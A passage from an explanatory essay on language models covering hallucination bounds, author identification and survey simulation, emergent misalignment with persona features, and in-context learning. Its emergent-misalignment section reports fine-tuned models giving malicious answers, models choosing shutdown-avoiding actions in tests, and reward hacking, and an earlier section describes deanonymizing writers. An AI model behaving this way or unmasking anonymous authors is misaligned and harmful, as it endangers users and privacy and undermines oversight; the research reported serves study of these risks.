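2. If someone sets aside a post at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that its lunch appears nowhere else in the corpus. A new post from the same source is much like the one set aside, so about 20 per cent of new posts will describe lunches missing from the corpus. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
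3. A calibrated model therefore has to give about 20 per cent of its probability to lunches it hasn't seen.
4. Nothing in the corpus shows which unseen lunches really happened, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20 per cent therefore goes to false statements.

The simplest version of the theorem holds with at least 99 per cent probability over training sets of *n* documents, as long as no unseen fact is much more likely than the others:

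$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300\times\text{true facts}}{\text{plausible false ones}} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a million posts, the last term is 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would make false statements at least about 19 per cent of the time. The third term is negligible for lunches, but for birthdays it is 0.82, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The lower bound for birthdays therefore falls below zero.

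Kalai and colleagues removed this weakness in 2025 by comparing writing with a yes-or-no test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the source and half are random errors. Any language model can take the test by accepting statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. Its error rate when writing is then at least about twice its error rate on the test, minus the ratio of valid statements to possible errors (only 1/364 for birthdays) and a term for miscalibration. The result also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know", and it applies to errors of any kind.

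Neither result makes every falsehood inevitable. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published paper usually appears in many places, and that rules determine the answers to sums. Their theorem therefore does not account for invented references or arithmetic errors, which need other explanations, such as limited capacity.

### Prediction and truth

A model that has never seen someone's birthday can predict it best by dividing its probability equally among 365 dates, which gives a loss of 8.5 bits. If the source always states a date, a model that gave 90 per cent of its probability to "I don't know" and divided the rest equally among the dates would have a loss of 11.8 bits. The first model predicts better, but the dates it writes are wrong 364 times out of 365.

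More data would reduce this conflict. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that exactly matched an error-free source would make no errors, though it would need a prohibitive amount of training data. But real text contains errors, and as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact in Kalai and Vempala's framework is any statement that the source can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates only if it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. It would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement missing from Wikipedia, but not if it copied one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

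Post-training can make a model's statements more accurate, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks work against this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. Deducting a hundredth of a point for each wrong birthday would be enough to make guessing score worse, on average, than admitting ignorance.

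## Predicting authors and survey respondents

Writing often reveals where people live, what they do and sometimes who they are, though no predictor can work out a stranger's birthday from text that doesn't mention it. Sutskever expected a good enough predictor to deduce people's thoughts and feelings from text, and Andreas's network inferred which type of author had written each encyclopedia article. Researchers have tested this idea on real people by asking language models to identify writers and to answer surveys as a particular person or group would.

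### What the author's identity is worth

Suppose 3,342 reviewers are equally likely to have written an anonymous review, and a predictor has an accurate model of how each of them writes. For each token, it can average the models' predictions, giving more weight to reviewers who are more likely to have written the text so far. However long the review is, the predictor's total log loss is then at most log₂ 3,342, or 11.7 bits, higher than that of a predictor told the reviewer's name at the start. Solomonoff induction has the same kind of guarantee, with programs in place of reviewers.

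If a predictor treats all reviewers alike, its total extra loss grows with the length of the text. For example, if knowing a reviewer's habits would lower the loss by 0.1 bits per token, ignoring them adds 50 bits over 500 tokens. So inferring the author lowers the loss, provided the training data contains enough of that author's text to learn from.

An author's habits measurably affect the log loss. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on the works of a different author. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson, rather than L. Frank Baum, wrote the 15th *Oz* book.

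### Guessing a writer's traits

A Reddit user who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this manoeuvre. GPT-4 made that inference in an example from *Beyond Memorization* by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023). They collected 520 Reddit profiles, labelled them by hand for eight attributes, and asked nine language models to infer the same attributes from each profile's comments.

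GPT-4's first guess about a writer matched the label 85.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 97.8 per cent for sex, 86.2 per cent for location and 62.5 per cent for income. Llama 2's accuracy was 51 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 66 per cent with 70 billion, so larger models seem to infer more about writers from their text.

The labels were the researchers' own judgements, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could also see which forum each comment came from. Many comments also state the attribute outright, so Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove names, places, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy then fell from 85.0 to 43.9 per cent on the easiest labels, but only from 69.2 to 61.5 per cent on the hardest, of which there were few.

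### Naming the writer

In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument (*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*) that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished draft. It also identified her as the author of a school progress report and of a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends who had published little, but for one of them it guessed two other members of the same online chat group. Piper suggests that people pick up turns of phrase from their subculture.

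Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested this by giving models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asking who wrote it. Their strictest test used 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models can't have memorized the answers.

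| Model | Reviews attributed to the right person |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

Guessing from the topic alone is a better baseline than picking one of the 3,342 reviewers at random, which would be right 0.03 per cent of the time. For 34 recent papers on language processing, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12 per cent of papers when given five keywords, and for 53 per cent when given the title and abstract. When asked to name the author from the full text, it was right for 76 per cent. Topic therefore accounts for much of the success, but the body of a paper adds evidence, which may include style, arguments and citations of the authors' own work. In a separate set of public peer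 reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80 per cent of reviewers who cited their own work and 17 per cent of those who didn't.

The models do well only on people who have published a lot. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92 per cent of stories by writers it had rated as very familiar from their names alone, and under 2 per cent of texts by people it had rated as unknown. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users, compared with 31 per cent of all the comments tested.

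Models may overcome the reversal curse for prolific writers because some documents put the author's name after the text, though most put it before. Written reasoning also helps where the link from text to name is weak. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum lifted accuracy from 8 to 38 per cent, perhaps because it could propose names and then check each against the text. For very familiar users, accuracy barely changed, from 88 to 89 per cent.

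An investigator can also identify people by the facts they mention. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues looked for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on the forum Hacker News, after removing names and links. Their system used language models to summarize each account, search for similar ones and compare the best candidates. When they tuned it so that 99 per cent of the matches it named were correct, it found 45.1 per cent of the people. An older method that compared lists of attributes such as employers and cities found 0.1 per cent. All these people had publicly linked their two accounts, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide.

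These results are good evidence that language models extract information about writers from text. They don't establish that a model represents a writer's beliefs, because a person can recognize a friend's handwriting without knowing what the friend thinks. Imitation may also be harder than recognition. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that language models still struggle to imitate the implicit writing styles of everyday authors.

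### Answering as a group would

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, asked whether GPT-3 could stand in for survey respondents. They wrote a short first-person biography from each real respondent's details, such as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, and GPT-3 continued the text with the simulated person's answers. They called the results silicon samples and used the term algorithmic fidelity for how closely a model reproduces the patterns of attitudes in different human groups.

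Conditioning on a biography corrects for the fact that the people who write online are not a representative sample. If *V* is a vote and *B* a biography, the estimate for a population is

$$P(V) \;=\; \sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B)$$

where *P*(*V* | *B*) comes from the model and *P*(*B*) from a representative survey. Suppose young people wrote 70 per cent of the training text but are only 40 per cent of voters. If 60 per cent of the young and 40 per cent of the old support a party, the text as a whole suggests 54 per cent support. Weighting by the true shares of voters gives 48 per cent.

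In the first test, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Argyle and colleagues then had 2,873 people judge whether people or a computer had written the lists. The judges attributed 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's to people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Four words give a judge very little evidence, though. The later tests covered voting and relationships between survey answers, and Argyle and colleagues report that GPT-3 reproduced the human patterns. They add that algorithmic fidelity doesn't imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

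Predictions of how a group will answer a survey can be accurate mostly because the group answers much like the whole country. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error by total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the predicted and real results to match. On questions held out of training, the error was 0.045 for the paper's specialized model, 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics, and 0.056 for using the national result for every group. The specialized model's predictions of how groups differed removed 19 per cent of the error left by the national result. It also correctly predicted the direction of group differences 84 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the statistical model. On new questions, however, Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples in its prompt had a lower error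 (0.033) than the specialized model (0.047).

### Answering as one person would

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated individuals in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also took surveys and personality tests and played economic games for money, then repeated the surveys, tests and games two weeks later. The researchers put each person's information into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person. The results below come from a revised version of the study that uses Claude Opus 5.5.

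The best-known result of the original study is that the simulated people were 85 per cent accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the share of answers they got right divided by the rate at which participants gave the same answers again two weeks later. The revised figures for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, show how much this division changes the result.

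| Method | Answers matched | Divided by participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer every time | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A method that ignores who is answering scores 75 per cent after normalization. Simulating people from their demographics closes about 5 per cent of the gap between that score and people's own consistency. Using the interview instead closes half of the gap, and using the interview and survey together closes two-thirds.

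A predictor can also match a person's answers more often than the person does when asked again. Suppose someone's mood decides their answer to a question, and they say yes 80 per cent of the time. Their answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but a predictor that always says yes is right 80 per cent of the time.

The interviews helped mainly because of the facts they contained. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-pointed summaries, which removed the participants' way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. The interviews stated the answers to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who was a full-time student probably had no boss.

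Another project built digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, from the public dataset *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies that compared the twins with the people they represent. It calculates accuracy by dividing the average error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from one. It also measures the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. One measure can be high while the other is low, as in this invented example of five people answering on a scale from 1 to 7.

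| | Answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | – | – |
| First set of twins | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.80 | None, since the twins don't vary |
| Second set of twins | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A study of average opinion would need the first set of twins, which has the right average and the higher accuracy but contains no information about how the people differ. The second set gets the average badly wrong but orders the people perfectly, so it would suit a study of who holds which opinion. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that the correlation depends on people as well as models, because nobody can predict the noise in human answers.

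### Too little variety and too much stereotype

Simulated respondents tend to be more alike than real ones, and their politics predict their answers more closely than real respondents' do. Park and colleagues measured several such distortions.

| Measure | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
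| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Share of all variation that lies along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |

Always choosing the most likely answer would produce all of these distortions. Suppose 70 per cent of conservatives and 30 per cent of liberals favour each of two policies. In a population with equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, the correlation between ideology and either policy is 0.4. If views on the two policies are otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In a simulation that gives each person the most likely answer, every conservative favours both policies and every liberal opposes both, so all three correlations become 1.

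That simulation would also match more individuals' answers, 70 per cent compared with 58 per cent if each answer were drawn at random with the correct probabilities. The same conflict arose with the biased coin. A researcher who asks even a perfect predictor for its best guess about each person should therefore expect too little variety in the group. Sampling answers from the predictor's probabilities would restore the variety.

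The problem is worse when the model has little information about the person. Simulations built from demographics agreed 75 per cent of the time with a simulation given no information about the person, but only 61 per cent of the time with the person. Simulations given the interview and survey agreed with the no-information simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time. A person's age, race and party leave most of their opinions undetermined, and the model fills in the rest with typical ones.

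Low variety also appears in tasks unrelated to opinions. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a standard exercise in which people say as many words as they can beginning with a given letter. Many models produced plausible average counts, but no model or combination of models reproduced the full range of human responses. One likely reason is that people simulated by the same model all share its vocabulary.

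A model's answers may also shift with the wording of a question or the order of the options, though such a shift is an error only if people's answers don't shift in the same way. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* kept the option order fixed, so its results apply to the particular set-ups it tested.

### How much post-training is to blame

Pretraining penalises a model that ignores minority views. Suppose 80 per cent of a group approve of a president, and a model gives approval a probability of 99 per cent. Its average loss on the answer is 0.8 × 0.014 + 0.2 × 6.64 = 1.34 bits, which is 0.62 bits above the entropy of 0.72. Post-training has no such penalty, since it rewards answers that raters prefer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared models' opinions with those of human groups and found that models trained on human feedback, such as OpenAI's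 text-davinci-003, tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. One example was an approval rating above 99 per cent for Joe Biden.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) reports that alignment, a form of post-training, reduces the conceptual diversity of language models. GPT-4's loss of calibration and GPT-3's better results on coin tosses also suggest that post-training distorts models' predictions. Argyle and colleagues' favourable results came from GPT-3 too, but they asked different questions from the study that found the collapse, so something other than post-training could explain the difference between the two studies' results.

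Post-training doesn't explain everything, however. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 are both chat assistants, but in Park and colleagues' tests GPT-4o lost little variety when simulating people from demographics, while Opus 5.5 lost much more. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. Compared with Opus 5.5 given demographics alone, the fine-tuned model reduced the distortions by a median of 69 per cent when given the interview and survey, but by only 28 per cent when given just demographics.

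### What people say and what they do

Adding the interviews did not make the simulations better at predicting choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 for simulations from demographics and 0.28 for giving everyone the average choice. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players' choices were closer than people's to the ones that maximize earnings. A two-hour interview records how people describe themselves, which may not help much in predicting how they divide money with a stranger.

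The simulations reproduced experiments more successfully. Across five published experiments, effect sizes among simulated participants had a correlation of 0.92 with those among real participants, but they were typically 4.9 times too large. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect size, so someone who planned a study from these simulations would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

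Well-known experiments and their results may also appear in training data. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) tried to rule out memorization by changing the details of three of the four classic studies it replicated. Larger models matched the human findings more closely in three of the four studies.

Predicting a person's answers accurately doesn't require a model of their mind. Park and colleagues used a standard statistical method, decision trees, trained on participants' demographics and other survey answers. The trees matched 72.6 per cent of General Social Survey answers, almost the same as the 72.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys. The trees had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same questions, while Opus 5.5 had to rely on what it had learned in training about how opinions go together. That knowledge is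 accurate about which way groups lean and about the views of people who have described themselves at length, but much less accurate about how widely people differ within a group and what they do when money is at stake.

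## Emergent misalignment and the persona account

The survey simulations started with a description of the person to imitate, but developers can also change a model's apparent character without describing one. In February 2025 Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported that models they had trained only to write unsafe code also gave malicious answers to questions about other subjects. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with human values and intentions.

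### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes a training set of 6,000 requests, such as "Write a function that copies a file", each followed by code with a security flaw. The examples did not point out the flaws. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and other large models on this set. When they asked for philosophical thoughts, one reply included "Humans should be enslaved by AI." Another reply suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

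The tuned models gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a set of 48. The lower rate is the better estimate because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions because they had produced interesting behaviour, but fixed the 48 in advance. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini was affected only when the question asked for code.

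The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two controls. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. A model trained on the same insecure code also showed none when the researchers rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect.

Other kinds of data can have a stronger effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on narrowly harmful datasets such as bad medical advice, and a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time.

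With insecure code, the effect is less reliable. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, running each experiment twice with different random seeds. Only the two largest assistants, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so in one of the two runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) found the effect in all four large models it tested. The table gives alignment scores out of 100 on the eight selected questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

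| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline comes from fine-tuning itself.

### What the code implies about its writer

The simulator view offers an explanation for emergent misalignment. If a pretrained model can continue text as many different characters, fine-tuning examples are evidence about which character is writing. Someone who inserts security flaws into code without disclosing them is probably not a conscientious assistant.

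Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, state this idea in general form in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit it to earlier writers, including janus and Andreas. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant. To predict how a training example will change the model, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

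Suppose, for illustration, that the Assistant could be one of three characters. When asked for ordinary code, a careful programmer writes flawed code 5 per cent of the time, a careless one 30 per cent, and a saboteur 90 per cent. When a student asks for flawed code to study, all three supply it 90 per cent of the time.

| Flawed replies seen | Careful | Careless | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
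| One, to an ordinary request | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| Three, to ordinary requests | 3% | 10% | 87% |
| Three, to a student's requests | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The last row corresponds to the educational control. Flawed code that a user asked for doesn't help tell the characters apart, so training on it shouldn't change the Assistant. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for inoculation prompting, a method of preventing emergent misalignment in which developers keep the bad replies in the training data but add a request for them.

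But the prediction depends heavily on the invented numbers. If careless programmers wrote flawed code as often as saboteurs, the careless character would stay three times as likely as the saboteur, and training should mostly produce a sloppy programmer with no ill will. Nobody has measured the corresponding probabilities in a real model, so the account could have explained either result.

Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation either. It lowers the log loss on the tuning examples, and a model that writes flawed code but is otherwise kind can have the same loss on them as one that is malicious about everything. The examples don't determine what the model will say about husbands or philosophy, so the coverage step fails for the tuning data. Those answers depend on what the network learned in pretraining and earlier post-training.

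### Persona features

Researchers at OpenAI looked for characters of this kind inside GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then worked in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, which made the copies broadly misaligned.
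2. They found the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on a set of test questions.
3. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and subtracted it from those of the misaligned copies, to see whether the answers changed.
4. They examined the text that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

Wang and colleagues called the most effective feature the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the tuned copies. The researchers limited the strength of each change so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

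The researchers selected these features for their effect on misalignment, so the effect itself is expected. The more informative findings are that features learned from pretraining text had such effects at all, and that the strongest ones respond to characters and tones of voice. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

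Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and turning features down brought misaligned models close to their original rates of such answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

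This is good evidence for the mechanism step, because the interventions changed behaviour in both directions. It's weaker evidence that the model represents a whole person with beliefs and goals, because a feature for the tone of villainous dialogue could have the same effects.

Reversing the misalignment took little training. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. The same number of training steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

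A good score on general questions can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on insecure code mixed with helpful and harmless replies. The models appeared aligned on the standard questions but became misaligned when the prompt began with an instruction about coding. This happened more often when the mixture contained more insecure code.

### Describing AI systems in pretraining text

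If a model builds the Assistant from characters in its pretraining text, stories and articles about AI should affect the Assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varying the text about AI. For one version, they removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the text, showing AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

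The researchers then described situations to each base model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between two actions. One action was bad but offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. There were two sets of questions, and the invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Bad action chosen, first set | Bad action chosen, second set |
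|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Examples of well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to new situations, while examples of badly behaved AI had little effect. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model and the 50 per cent expected from picking at random.

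The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary model after post-training, which a simple version of the persona account wouldn't predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to represent bad behaviour before training can target it.

Choosing between two written options is a weak test of how an AI system would act, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per version. They also tried to prevent emergent misalignment with their method, but failed.

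### Rival explanations

Becoming harmful in general may be easier for a network to learn than writing bad code while staying helpful elsewhere, because the narrow behaviour also requires learning when to apply it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as judged by its efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model to give risky financial advice and tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. No schedule they tried gave clearly better alignment without the model also learning the advice less well.

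This explanation is compatible with the persona account, which holds that the general solution is easy because the model already learned to represent villains during pretraining. The two explanations differ when the fine-tuning data are odd but harmless. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The persona account can explain this as a shift towards a 19th-century writer, whereas a general "be harmful" direction can't explain it.

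Other results fit the persona account less well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions. The most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones, and upvoted answers hardly suggest a malicious character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A dishonest character might give harmful answers while claiming to be aligned, but so might a network that had learned harmful answers without any unified character.

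*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. If that were the whole cause, fine-tuning should not misalign a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion may still contribute, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more.

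Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different personas. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating in 19 per cent of its answers. This rose to 48 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 per cent after insecure code. If training had only replaced the Assistant with a darker character, the other personas should have answered much as before. The models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so the damage wasn't a general loss of ability. But fine-tuning on secure code, which is harmless, caused much of the same change.

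Timing also helps to compare the explanations. If the model learns to write insecure code by adopting a darker character, the character and the code should appear together. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task, on average, before misalignment became statistically detectable, and they conclude that misalignment results from training for too long. Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that a hidden change may come earlier, since the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, even though the model's answers still showed no misalignment at that level.

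The most direct test would change what a model has read about the link between a narrow fault and a bad character, then train it on the fault. Researchers at Anthropic did something close to this with reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that the emergent misalignment disappeared after the researchers used pretraining-style documents to break the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. This suggests that a model's learned associations affect whether training on a narrow fault leads to broader misalignment, as the persona account predicts. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AI systems behaving well but weren't designed to break such a link, which may be why they didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

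### What "Simulators" predicted

"Simulators" did not predict emergent misalignment. The persona account rests on janus's claim that a predictor can play characters with any goals, but that claim doesn't imply which character 6,000 pieces of flawed code would bring out, or that training on them would affect conversations about marriage. Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before publication found Betley and colleagues' results highly unexpected, although janus's essay was by then more than two years old. The pretraining experiments are a fairer test of the persona account because the researchers set out to check what it implied, and their results were mixed.

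The persona account also leaves open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in a chatbot. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, stopping just before the result. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two about equal probability. The Assistant isn't speaking at that point, so either its preferences affect how the model predicts other people's words, or they have become preferences of the network as a whole. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence is enough to tell which.

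## Learned optimization and planning inside predictors

Marks and colleagues' coin-toss experiment left open whether a network can have preferences apart from those of the characters it plays. *Risks from Learned Optimization* raised a related possibility, that training could produce an inner optimizer. Discussions of inner optimizers often conflate three claims: that a model runs an optimization procedure on the examples in its prompt, that it searches over text it might write, and that it has a goal of its own. Either of the first two can be true without the third. A statistics program optimizes when it fits a line to data, and a chess program searches through moves, but neither has aims outside its task.

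### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a base model will usually continue with "maison". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from the prompt while its parameters stay fixed. One proposed explanation is that the network holds a smaller model in its activations and trains it on the examples by gradient descent, the same procedure that trained the network.

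von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of this procedure exactly. Their layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the operation that normally turns attention scores into positive weights adding up to 1.

Suppose a prompt gives the answer 3 for the input 1 and the answer 6 for the input 2, then asks for the answer to 4. The rule is to multiply by 3, so the right answer is 12. Let the small model be a single number *w* that multiplies the input, starting at 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes it to

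$$w' \;=\; w + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\,x_i$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are the inputs and answers, *N* is the number of examples and η is the learning rate. With η at 0.2, *w* becomes 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, and the prediction for 4 is 6.

The attention layer makes the same prediction without explicitly computing *w*. It multiplies the new input by each example's input to get a score, then uses the scores to weight their answers.

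| Example | Score (new input × example's input) | Answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gives 3 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 gives 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 6 | 48 |

The products add up to 60, and multiplying by 0.1 gives a prediction of 6. The layer also replaces each example's answer with the error that remains, 1.5 for the first and 3 for the second. A second layer repeats the sum with these errors and adds 0.1 × (4 × 1.5 + 8 × 3) = 3, which brings the prediction to 9. A third layer brings it to 10.5.

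This only shows that suitable parameters exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear-attention layers on random regression problems. After a simple rescaling, the trained parameters matched the ones they had constructed by hand, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and gradient descent also did similarly badly on inputs larger than those in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that networks with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

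### Closer to the perfect predictor, further from gradient descent

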